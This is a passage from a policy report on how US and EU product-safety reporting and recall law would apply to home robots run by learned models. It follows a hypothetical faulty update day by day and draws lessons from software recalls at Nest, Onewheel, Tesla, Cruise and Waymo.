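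Section 6(b) of the Act bars the CPSC from publishing a company's hazard report except in a few situations. The agency can publish the report with the company's consent, after filing a complaint against the product, or after accepting a settlement that includes a remedy. It can also publish if it formally finds that public health and safety require it, has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule, or goes to court over an imminent hazard.

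The CPSC can more easily release other information that identifies a manufacturer, but it must normally give the manufacturer 15 days' notice and take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. The manufacturer can ask a court to block publication.

A decent argument for this secrecy is that a first report is often only a suspicion, and companies would put off filing if each one made headlines. But secrecy also keeps the report from other families, who could keep children away from the robot if they knew. With monthly updates, a dangerous version could be released and replaced before the public learned that its maker had reported it.

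### Two companies that reported late

A company that knowingly fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $120,000 per violation, and up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* set these maximums, which have applied since January 2022. The agency revises them every five years, and its next schedule, for violations from January 2027, was due by 1 December 2026.

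In August 2026 the treadmill company Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay a civil penalty of $16.875 million, about 98% of the maximum for a series of violations. According to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026), some of its treadmills sped up, slowed down or stopped without any input from the user. Between March 2018 and October 2022 the company received at least 874 reports of the problem, 71 of them involving injuries. It changed production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard, but the recall didn't come until October 2022. The company had already paid two penalties for similar failures (Feldman, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026), so the settlement also requires a permanent product-safety position, annual audits and three years of sworn reports.

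Shimano, the Japanese maker of bicycle parts, agreed in March to pay a penalty of $11.5 million, or about $17 for each of roughly 680,000 cranksets that could come apart during a ride. CPSC's *Proposed Settlement Agreement, Stipulation, Order and Judgment, etc.; Shimano, Inc* (2026) sets out the staff's charges, but Shimano admitted no violation. Shimano received thousands of warranty claims and dozens of injury reports worldwide between 2013 and 2022, and made nine rounds of design and manufacturing changes to reduce the problem. It announced a recall in September 2023, about ten years after the first claims.

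In both cases the CPSC used the companies' improvements as evidence that they had known about the hazard. A robot company's improvements would be much better documented, because every set of weights has a version number and a release date, and usually a note about what it was meant to improve.

Lying to the CPSC can lead to criminal charges. According to Crowell & Moring's *When Silence Speaks*, the importer Royal Sovereign allegedly knew of about 16 fires in its portable air conditioners in July 2010 but told the agency of only two that November. At least 12 more fires followed, and the company reported nothing more until June 2021. It later pleaded guilty to failing to report. The retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, which had sold the air conditioners, paid $9 million for its own failure to report.

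Penalties are large but rare. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance* reports at least five penalties for late reporting above $15 million since 2023. But the CPSC reached only two penalty settlements of any size in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle CPSC* (2026).

The cap on penalties for a series of violations also limits deterrence. The Act counts each product involved as a separate violation, so late reporting on 10,000 robots could in theory bring penalties of $1.2 billion. The cap reduces this to $17.15 million, or $1,715 for each $20,000 robot. Peloton's $19 million penalty could exceed the cap because it also settled charges, announced by CPSC, that the company had distributed 38 treadmills after their recall. A bill described by the Office of Senator Welch (2026) would remove this cap and raise the maximum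 for a single violation to $250,000.

### European deadlines

EU law has no single equivalent of Section 15(b). The table compares the American duty with the four European duties most likely to matter for a robot.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 15(b) | Information pointing to a possible substantial product hazard or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | CPSC | Confidential, with exceptions |
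| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 20 | An accident that kills someone or seriously affects their health or safety | Without undue delay after the maker learns of it | Authority where the accident happened | None for the notice itself |
| Radio Equipment Directive, Article 10 | Reason to believe that a non-compliant product presents a risk | Immediately | Authorities wherever the maker sold the product | Public alert if an authority issues one |
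| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as death or serious harm to health | 15 days at most, or 10 for a death | Authority where the incident happened | None for the notice itself |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The maker must inform affected users |

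Article 20 is the most important of these when a child is injured. Unlike the Regulation's rules on complaint registers, it applies even to a robot with Wi-Fi. It covers accidents "caused by" a product but describes them as occurrences "associated with the use of a product", so a company shouldn't wait for its engineers to prove the cause. Temporary harm counts. Near misses and light bumps don't count under Article 20, but enough of them could give the company reason to believe that the robot presents a risk under the radio rules.

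Article 73 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but like the Act's monitoring duties, it will have little effect on physical products before August 2028. Even then, it will probably not cover most home robots.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and they cover products sold before that date. After the two early notices, the company must file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notice for a security incident. These duties apply even if nobody is hurt, but only when the cause is a security problem, so the Act wouldn't require a report about the example fleet's badly chosen training reward.

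### Reporting crashes without finding a defect

Carmakers in the United States have a simpler duty. In 2021 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing general order that requires named companies to report certain crashes even if no one suspects a defect. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed while a person supervises.

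Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, a company has had five days, up from one, to report a serious crash if the automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies also report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. The amendment ended the requirement to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car needed towing.

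NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months of reports and included 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. The order has helped the agency find patterns that a single crash would not have revealed. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or other poor visibility while the company's "Full Self-Driving" system was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

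Under the order, an incomplete report is also a clear violation that the agency can pursue. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company's first reports left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million.

The data have serious weaknesses, several of which NHTSA warns about. Companies don't have to report how many miles their systems drive, so the reports alone can't show which system has the highest crash rate. Waymo's researchers can calculate crash rates for its robotaxis because Waymo knows and publishes their mileage. Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes, and one whose cars send it no data may never hear of a crash. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in the first release, partly because it had more cars with such systems and partly because those cars send it more data.

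Reports can also be late. In August 2025 NHTSA began an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the description of the crash confidential, though outsiders would need both to judge a software update.

Even so, a similar order would suit home robots well. Under Section 15(b), a company has to judge whether its product may be defective, which is very arguable when a learned model has no faulty part. The company can much more easily decide whether a robot touched someone who then needed medical treatment. It could also report total robot-hours for each model version every month, which would supply the denominator missing from the car data.

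The CPSC may not need a new law to require written reports, because Section 27 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets it demand them by general order for a specific regulatory or enforcement purpose. A company might argue that routine monitoring of a new kind of product is not specific enough.

### The example, day by day

Suppose the faulty update goes out on a Monday, day 1, and there are no public holidays.

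On day 4 the company receives its first complaint, about a bumped elbow. One harmless bump is unlikely to require a report anywhere. In the United States the company should still look into it, because the CPSC may later ask what a careful investigation would have found.

The third complaint arrives on day 11, a Thursday. All three describe a robot reaching past someone in a chair, and all three robots run the new version. The old version caused about one contact a month across the fleet. Nobody is hurt, but the company knows its robots carry hot drinks.

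Lawyers could reasonably disagree about this day. The cautious view is that three similar contacts in 11 days point to a defect that could scald someone. On that view, the company can investigate until day 25 and must report by day 26. If the complaints also take the full five working days to reach the right person, the deadline moves to day 33, after the next monthly update has gone out. In the EU, Article 20 doesn't apply yet, but the company may already have reason to believe that the robot presents a risk.

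At the rates from earlier sections, about four more contacts would be expected in the two weeks from day 11 to day 25, with a one-in-twelve chance of a scald. In this scenario, the child is scalded on day 19, a Friday, and her parents phone the company that evening.

If the burn is severe, the company should report to the CPSC by Monday evening, day 22. It could say it needs longer to investigate, but with three similar complaints on file it would struggle to show that it was unsure. If the family lives in Germany, the Article 20 duty begins with Friday's phone call, and the company must notify the German authority even though it doesn't yet know why the arm touched the child. An order modelled on NHTSA's would set a deadline of day 24.

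On day 24, a Wednesday, an engineer drives the robot past a child-sized dummy with each software version and finds that the update caused the shortcut. If the company still hasn't reported to the CPSC, it now has 24 hours to do so. In the EU, it must immediately inform the authorities in every member state where it sold the robot, because it now has clear evidence of a risk.

If the robot were high-risk and Article 73 applied, the company would have to report as soon as it established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the burn, and no later than day 34, 15 days after the phone call. Article 73 also bars a company from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The company should still be able to restore last month's weights that night if it keeps the faulty version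 and its logs.

### When several makers use one model

All this assumes that one company receives every complaint. Suppose instead that five companies each have 2,000 robots and buy their movement model from the same supplier. The supplier's update causes one contact per 100,000 robot-hours, as before.

Each company should then expect 1.8 of the nine contacts that occur across all five companies in a month. If contacts occur independently, any given company has a 27% chance of seeing three or more that month, while someone who could see all the complaints would have a 99% chance of seeing at least three. At least one of the five companies will probably reach three, but it won't know that the other four are selling robots with the same fault. When one company's robot burns a child, the other companies may have no record of anything worse than a bumped elbow.

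American reporting law does little to connect these cases. The company whose robot burned the child reports to the CPSC, and confidentiality rules generally prevent the agency from telling the others. The CPSC suggests that companies ask others in their supply chain whether anyone has reported, but the other four would need a reason to ask. Section 6(c) of the Act requires the agency, where practicable, to tell manufacturers about any significant risk of injury from their own products. The CPSC could then warn the other four without handing over the first company's report, but only if it knew they used the same model.

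The model supplier is best placed to notice a pattern in the contacts, since all five robot companies are its customers. It may have its own duty to report, but that depends on whether model weights count as a component part and their developer as a manufacturer, which is unsettled. Even if the supplier has that duty, it may never hear about the contacts, because robot companies have little reason to tell it about complaints that could lead to a lawsuit.

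In Europe, accident notices go to the country where the accident happened, so the relevant reports could be spread across five national authorities. Article 20 requires the notice to include the product's type and identification number, but not the name of the model inside it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty could cover a large language model used as a planner, but almost certainly not a small movement model.

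The Takata airbag recalls show how long such a gap can last. Honda began recalling cars in the United States in 2008 because airbag inflators made by its supplier Takata could burst and spray metal fragments. Other carmakers that used Takata's inflators didn't start their own American recalls for the defect until 2013. Although Honda's recall was public, the other carmakers depended on Takata to know whether their own inflators were affected, and Takata had blamed the ruptures on faults in particular production batches.

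The simplest improvement would be to require every hazard report to name the supplier and exact version of each model on the robot, so that a regulator could search reports by model and version. Robot companies could also use their supply contracts to require the model developer to collect incident reports from all its customers and share any patterns without naming anyone. A small robot company may not have the bargaining power to get a large AI developer to agree to such a clause.

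## How recalls work and when an update can serve as the remedy

By day 24 the example company knows that its update taught the robots to reach past people's shoulders, but it still has to remove that hazard from 10,000 homes. Companies usually do this through a recall. In the United States, a recall can mean a repair, a replacement or a refund, and customers often don't have to send anything back.

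### An American recall, step by step

The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) describes five stages in the recall process. CPSC staff open a case, decide whether the product has a defect that creates a substantial product hazard (the "preliminary determination"), negotiate a corrective action plan with the company, monitor how the company carries it out, and close the case. Staff also sort hazards into classes A to D. A hazard is class A if death or grievous injury is likely, or if serious injury is very likely. The commissioners must vote on the plan in class A cases. The example fleet's hazard would probably be class B, because a severe scald is possible but not likely.

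The agency took more than three months to reach a preliminary determination in 78 of 131 cases from 2016 to 2019, and more than a year in six. Its targets allowed 85 working days for that step and another 90 to agree on a plan, or 35 weeks altogether. If the faulty version stayed on every robot for 35 weeks, the expected totals across the fleet would be about 74 contacts and one or two scalds.

The company would have replaced that version about eight times by then. CPSC staff would be negotiating over software that no robot was running, while newer versions, trained with the same reward for speed, might still take the shortcut. A corrective action plan for a robot therefore has to describe the behaviour that must stop as well as the software version that showed it.

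A company can skip the preliminary determination by joining the CPSC's Fast Track programme. The CPSC requires it to stop selling the product immediately and be ready to start the recall within 20 working days of its report. If the example company reports on day 22, it has until day 50. According to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*, the remedy must be a full refund, or a replacement or repair that the company has fully tested and can support with technical documents. The company must also issue a joint news release with the agency, write to its distributors and post notices on its website and social media.

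New model weights can count as a repair, but checking that the file installs correctly should not be enough to call them "fully tested." For this hazard, the company should at least have the robot repeat the deliveries past a child-sized dummy.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) describes the negotiated plan as a signed document with "no legally binding effect", though the CPSC can seek broader action if new facts emerge. The agency's 2013 proposal, *Voluntary Remedial Actions and Guidelines for Voluntary Recall Notices*, would have made these plans legally binding, but it was never finalised. To get a binding promise, CPSC staff can negotiate a consent order, which the company must follow once the commissioners accept it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

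Companies are supposed to file monthly progress reports during a recall. GAO found that only about 61% of companies filed more than three-quarters of them, and a quarter filed fewer than half. One report covered ten months instead of one. CPSC staff also make checks, such as visiting shops to see whether the product is off the shelves, but they averaged fewer than nine per recall. Staff would learn very little from shop visits about a robot that its maker sells online, so testing a few updated robots would be more useful.

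If the company refuses to act, the CPSC can publish a warning on its own, as it did with Peloton's treadmill. It can also seek an order requiring the company to notify the public and to repair, replace or refund the product. The commissioners decide after a hearing, and the company can challenge their order in court. GAO counted six such cases between 2010 and 2020. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. The product can stay on sale during the case unless a court stops the sales.

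### The European route

In the EU, either the company or a national authority can start a recall. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before ordering one, but in an emergency it can order the recall before the company responds. This process is much quicker than an American hearing.

Articles 35 to 37 of the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation set out what a company must do for its customers in a recall. These articles apply even to a robot with Wi-Fi, unlike many of the Regulation's duties on manufacturers. The company must directly notify every affected customer it can identify, using the contact details it already has. A written notice must have the headline "Product safety recall" and describe the hazard without playing it down. The company can't call the recall "voluntary" or "precautionary", or mention that nobody has reported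 an accident.

The notice must also tell people to stop using the product immediately. The European Commission's *Recall template* allows an exception if the product is safe for now under conditions stated in the notice. The example company might write that owners can keep using the robot as long as it carries nothing hot, but this would be risky advice for a robot that follows spoken requests from children.

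Under EU law, a company must normally let customers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, and a refund must at least equal the price they paid. The company can offer a single remedy if the others are impossible or would cost disproportionately more. Refunding 10,000 robots at $20,000 each would cost $200 million, while restoring last month's weights costs almost nothing, so the example company could probably offer only the update. Customers are entitled to a refund if the company doesn't complete the repair within a reasonable time and without significantly inconveniencing them. In the US, an order can let the company deduct an allowance for use from the refund once a customer has had the product for a year.

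According to the European Commission's guidelines, customers have no deadline for claiming these remedies and don't have to prove that their own robot is dangerous. They can claim from the company running the recall even if they bought the robot from a shop.

It is unclear whether an over-the-air update counts as a recall. The Regulation defines a recall as any measure "aimed at achieving the return" of a product that consumers already have. An update is meant to fix the robot without a return, so a company could argue that it isn't a recall and that customers are owed neither the notice nor the choice of remedies. But Article 37 lists repair as a recall remedy and provides for companies to supply software updates for repairs that customers carry out themselves. The Commission's template for recall notices also includes a software update among the actions a notice might request.

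It is an unsettled question, but the second reading fits the Regulation's purpose better.

According to Cooley's *The EU's General Product Safety Regulation* (2025), EU rules presume a serious risk when a company recalls a product because it is dangerous. This presumption gives companies another reason to call a safety fix an ordinary update.

### Nest Protect

One of the earliest recalls carried out by automatic update was of the Nest Protect, a smoke alarm that let people silence some alerts by waving an arm at it. The company found that the alarm's algorithm could mistake other movements for a wave, so someone moving near the alarm during a fire could have delayed its sound.

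Nest made the problem public and stopped sales in early April 2014. On 21 May the CPSC announced a recall of about 440,000 alarms, and the remedy was an update that switched the gesture feature off. According to the CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), alarms that were online and linked to a Nest account received the update automatically. Nest had no reports of incidents, injuries or damage.

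Nest's announcement came about seven weeks before the CPSC's. A CPSC spokesman told the journalist Jon Gold that companies typically come to the agency first, so that its technical staff can check the proposed remedy before anyone announces it. Nest's customers learned of the danger sooner, but a hurried fix to a smoke alarm could have created a new fault. Switching off one feature was fairly safe to do before the agency had finished its review, but retraining a robot's movement model would not be.

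The Nest Protect recall is a good precedent for home robots because nothing in the alarm had broken. Its software misinterpreted what people were doing. No one had been hurt when the CPSC accepted the removal of the software function responsible as a repair.

### Onewheel

The Onewheel is a one-wheeled electric skateboard whose motor keeps the rider balanced. If the rider exceeds the board's limits, it can stop balancing and throw them off. In November 2022 the CPSC warned people to stop riding it and said the maker, Future Motion, had refused to agree to an acceptable recall. The company rejected the warning as alarmist.

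CPSC and Future Motion jointly announced a recall ten months later. It covered all 300,000 Onewheel boards sold since 2014, according to CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* (2023). Future Motion had received dozens of incident reports, including reports of four deaths between 2019 and 2021. In at least three of the deaths, the rider was not wearing a helmet.

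For four of the six models, the remedy was new firmware that makes the board buzz as it nears its limits. Owners had to install it through an app, and for three of those models it could take up to six weeks to arrive. Owners of the two oldest models could get a partial refund as store credit after confirming that they had disposed of the board. In the EU, store credit worth less than the purchase price would not meet the minimum for a refund.

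Calling a remedy like this a "recall" makes clear to owners that the product can kill them and that they should stop using it until they have installed the fix, whereas "firmware update" suggests that the fix can wait. Companies tend to dislike the word "recall" here, and their objection is fair in ordinary English, since most of the boards stayed with their owners.

The buzz is a weaker remedy than Nest's because the board can still throw a rider who doesn't notice the warning or slow down in time. The equivalent for the example fleet would be a robot that announces "hot drink coming" but still reaches past the child. A warning may be the best available remedy for a board that has to balance a person with limited motor power, but it would be hard to justify for a robot that can take a longer route.

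### How many owners respond

Most owners don't respond to ordinary recalls. According to Kids In Danger's *Two days at CPSC talking about recall effectiveness and agency priorities* (2017), the correction rate for products already in consumers' hands was below 10%. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 closed CPSC cases, but that figure includes products still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, which are easy to retrieve.

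The true rate may be lower still. Kids In Danger, a consumer group, points out that recalls with poor responses tend to stay open longer, so the data on closed cases leave them out. But GAO notes that some people throw a cheap product away without claiming the remedy, which removes the hazard but doesn't count as a correction. Few people would throw away a $20,000 robot. Its maker would have every buyer's address and could notify them directly, which both Williams and Kids In Danger report works best.

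Automatic delivery makes a much bigger difference. If only 10% of owners acted on a letter, 9,000 robots would keep the faulty version and cause about eight contacts a month. If an automatic update reached 97% of the fleet, the remaining 300 robots would cause about one contact every four months.

It also makes the correction rate a less useful measure of success. A company can report that 99% of its robots have installed an update, but this doesn't show that the update worked. Some participants at Williams's workshop wanted regulators to look at incident rates as well. A robot company could check them within a day. At the rates used earlier, the whole fleet would reach past seated people with hot drinks about 1,750 times a day on the faulty version and about 50 times on the old one. If the number stayed near 1,750 after the update, the recall would have failed.

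### Choosing a remedy for the example fleet

The company has five realistic options.

| Remedy | Effect on the hazard | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restore last month's weights | Contacts fall from about nine a month to one | Owners lose whatever else the update improved |
| Stop the robots carrying hot drinks | Prevents most scalds | The robots still bump into people, and owners lose a function they paid for |
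| Tighten the force limits | Almost none, because the touch was already gentle | The robots may struggle with heavy doors |
| Stop every robot remotely | Removes the hazard while the robots are off | People who depend on a robot lose its help |
| Refund and collect the robots | Removes the hazard from each home that takes part | Up to $200 million, and weeks or months of delay |

Restoring the old weights is the best first step. The old version has run for about 900,000 robot-hours in real homes, so the company knows far more about it than about any new fix it could train in a week. But the company has to check that the old weights still work with the current planner and app, and that restoring them doesn't reopen a security hole. If the faulty update also made the robots drop fewer pans, some of those accidents will return.

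Within hours, the company could stop the robots from carrying hot drinks while it retests the old weights. If a robot's planner calls separate skills, the company may only need to block one of them. If a single model produces every movement, there may be no separate skill to block, and the company would need a rule that makes the robot refuse the request. Owners would find ways around such a rule, so it works better as a stopgap than as a permanent remedy.

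A remote stop makes sense when the company doesn't know what caused an injury, or when the next one could be fatal. Unlike an ordinary manufacturer, a robot company can enforce a request to stop using its product. Before stopping, the robot should put down whatever it is holding and return to a safe position. The company also has to protect the stop command from attackers, who could use it to disable every robot at once.

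The Consumer Product Safety Act doesn't list a remote stop among the remedies the CPSC can order, so the agency would probably need the company's agreement, at least for a stop without a repair or refund.

Refunds are for hazards that software can't fix, such as a robot so heavy that it could injure a toddler if it fell. A young company might not have the money for refunds, because it would probably have spent it on building the robots.

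### Robots that miss the update

Nest told owners of unconnected alarms to connect them immediately, and asked everyone else to confirm in the app that the feature was off. The owners who were hardest to reach therefore had the most to do. Some robot owners will also keep their robots offline, for privacy or because their Wi-Fi is poor, and the company may not know who bought a robot second-hand.

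If a robot can't download the update, the company can send its owner a letter, a memory stick or a technician. In the EU, the company must offer a remedy without significant inconvenience to the owner and pay for collection if the product isn't portable. A 30-kilogram robot arguably isn't. In the United States, foreign-made robots can receive safety updates only while the FCC's waiver lasts.

A robot could also protect people without receiving notice of a particular fault. If it hadn't been able to check for safety notices for 30 days, it could stop carrying hot drinks and handling knives until it reconnected. But if the maker went bankrupt and its servers shut down, all its robots would lose those functions a month later. Someone else would have to take over issuing the notices, or owners would need a way to restore the functions after seeing a clear warning.

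Other owners will have robots that are online but will refuse the update. They may have good reasons, such as a previous update that made their robot clumsier. American product safety law gives the CPSC power over companies and does not require owners to accept a repair. But it prohibits anyone from selling a recalled product, so an owner who refuses the fix may be unable to sell the robot legally.

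It would be reasonable to let owners decline updates that add new chores but not updates that fix safety problems, because guests and children, who don't get to choose, share the risk.

The company can make a safety update easier to accept by keeping it small and separate from other changes. That is difficult when one file of weights controls every movement, but the company can usually release a restored old version or a new planner rule separately.

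### When the fix removes something people paid for

Nest's customers lost an advertised feature, gesture control, but for most of them the loss was small because the alarm still detected smoke. If a similar update stopped a home robot from carrying drinks, an owner who bought it because her hands shake too much to carry tea would lose the main thing she paid for.

EU recall law has few rules on updates that make a product safe by removing a function. A replacement must have at least the same value and quality as the original, but the Regulation sets no such condition for a repair. The owner may do better under sales law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer who has received a recall remedy can't also bring a claim against the seller on the ground that the product was dangerous, but the seller remains liable if the product fails to match the contract in other ways. The owner could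 argue that a robot that can no longer carry tea doesn't match the contract, and ask for a lower price or her money back. The seller would reply that her claim concerns the same safety issue as the recall.

In the United States, the owner of a recalled robot that loses an important function in an update would mostly have to rely on her contract, the warranty and state consumer law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could help by refusing to accept the removal of that function as a complete repair. In a negotiated plan, it could ask the company to offer refunds to owners who want them, or to restore the function by a set date.

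### Fixing the fault without telling anyone

The company could restore the old weights overnight and describe the change as "improved movement". Most robots would then be safer without their owners having to do anything.

This would still leave several people worse off. Owners of offline robots wouldn't know they had a dangerous version. The burned child's parents might never learn the company had found the cause. Other companies using the same movement model would get no warning. The next training run might bring the shortcut back, and nobody outside the company would know to look for it.

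In the United States, the company would still have to report the hazard to the CPSC, which could then ask for a public notice. In the EU, it would have to tell the authorities under the radio rules, but its duty to tell customers is less certain. Article 35 requires companies to notify customers directly of a recall or of information they need to use the product safely. If an automatic update isn't a recall and has already removed the danger, the company could argue that its customers need no information. That argument fails for offline robots, because they haven't received the update and their owners clearly need to know about the danger.

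The best argument for silence is that people stop reading notices if they get too many. Industry representatives at the 2017 workshop said consumers were already "fatigued" by recalls, according to Kids In Danger. If a robot gets 12 updates a year and each one fixes a few minor hazards, owners would soon ignore a full recall notice every month. One suggestion Williams recorded was to distinguish more clearly between serious and less serious recalls.

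A robot company could send a formal notice whenever a fault could have caused a serious injury or the owner needs to act. It could list smaller safety fixes in a public log, with the versions that introduced and removed each fault. The fault that led robots to take a shortcut past people's shoulders would need a formal notice even if every robot already had the fix, because it could have caused a serious injury.

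### Who can compel a recall now

The CPSC spent about a year without enough commissioners to make formal decisions. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Democratic commissioners Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka. They had just voted to keep Department of Government Efficiency representatives, who were to dismiss staff, out of the agency's headquarters, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). Another commissioner left that August, leaving Feldman as the only commissioner and the agency without a quorum.

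A federal judge reinstated the three dismissed members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), but the Supreme Court put his decision on hold in July 2025. In June 2026 the Court ruled in a separate case that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A federal appeals court upheld the CPSC dismissals in September, and the judge closed the case on 30 November.

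The quorum returned on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The commissioners can again vote on plans for the most dangerous products and order a recall after a hearing. Without a quorum, a company could have argued that any such order was invalid. But the commissioners no longer have legal protection against dismissal, so a president who disliked a case against a robot company could remove the people deciding it.

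It is harder to tell whether the agency has enough staff to bring such a case. After more than a year of cuts, former staff fear the CPSC is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). National outlets covered the investigation, including Scripps News in *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog* (2026).

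The CPSC describes the same period very differently. In September, Feldman spoke of "unprecedented enforcement results" and "record-setting results". In October, the agency announced that its independent inspector general had credited its leadership with progress on long-standing management problems. Two days later, Feldman gave a speech promoting the agency's criminal enforcement against trade fraud and dangerous products (CPSC, 2026).

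Both accounts could be true, because a smaller agency can still set records in the easier kinds of cases. GAO found that between 2016 and 2019 the CPSC identified 82% of violations of mandatory rules through import checks. The most common violations were missing tracking labels and lead in children's products, which an inspector can check against a clear rule. In a case against the example company, CPSC staff would have no such rule. They would have to test a learned model, show that its behaviour is a defect and, if the company refused a recall, defend that finding in a hearing that could easily last more than a year.

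## What software recalls of cars show

Car recalls are the best evidence on whether an update can repair learned behaviour in a product already in use. Driver-assistance systems and robotaxis use neural networks to interpret camera images and, increasingly, plan movements. Tesla and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can change how a whole fleet drives by sending it new software. Neither needs approval first, because the United States doesn't apply UN Regulation 156, under which authorities elsewhere audit carmakers' update procedures.

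NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, treats a software update that removes a safety defect as a recall. When it acknowledged a Waymo recall in 2026, it listed new software as the remedy and reminded the company to submit copies of its notices, much as it would for a faulty brake. A carmaker must report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. The report gives the defective behaviour, the number of vehicles, the remedy and a dated account of how the company found the problem. NHTSA publishes these reports, whereas the CPSC must keep most hazard reports confidential. But the company writes the account itself, often before anyone can know whether the remedy worked.

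### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 crashes, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the crash. In 59 of those, it was at least five seconds. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely it let them use it.

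Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began. The software update made some alerts larger and checked drivers' attention more strictly in certain situations. It also suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. An optional setting let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With that setting on, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.

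In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, listed 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the old and new software began their warnings. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released two other safety updates outside the recall, including one to reduce hydroplaning crashes. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he found it hard to believe Tesla had much analysis showing that the changes would improve safety.

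The 20 crashes show that the update did not end the problem, but not how much it helped. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. Twenty crashes in four and a half months is fewer than five a month. This apparent fall of almost three quarters probably overstates the update's effect, because the cars received it gradually and NHTSA's count was preliminary.

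A proper comparison needs the number of miles driven with each version and a more complete count of crashes. Tesla generally receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the update. More than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

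### Cruise's response to a collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. Its software wrongly classified this as a side collision, for which the usual response was to pull over, so the robotaxi drove on and dragged her.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a three-week review of past driving data and simulations. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits the day after the review ended, and Cruise then took all its driverless cars off the road. In early November, about five weeks after the collision, it recalled the software on 950 vehicles.

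Cruise said that with its new software, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Engineers can check a claim like that by replaying the recorded event with both versions of the software. A replay is good evidence about that event, but much weaker evidence about what the new version would do after a different unusual collision.

Driving could hardly have settled the question. By the 3/n rule used earlier for robot-hours, the cars would have to drive 30 million miles without a recurrence to show that the rate is below one per 10 million miles. That would take over ten months if each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 million miles would take more than eight years.

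The new software never drove members of the public without a supervisor on board. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, and NHTSA closed its inquiry the next month. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists the recall and the absence of Cruise software from public roads as reasons for the closure. The case therefore can't show whether the remedy would have lasted.

### Waymo's repeated recalls

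Waymo's record is longer. Its first two recalls, in 2024, followed collisions with a towed pickup truck and a utility pole. The table lists six later recalls.

| Filed | Behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Update, complete in December 2024 | NHTSA closed its inquiry in July 2025 |
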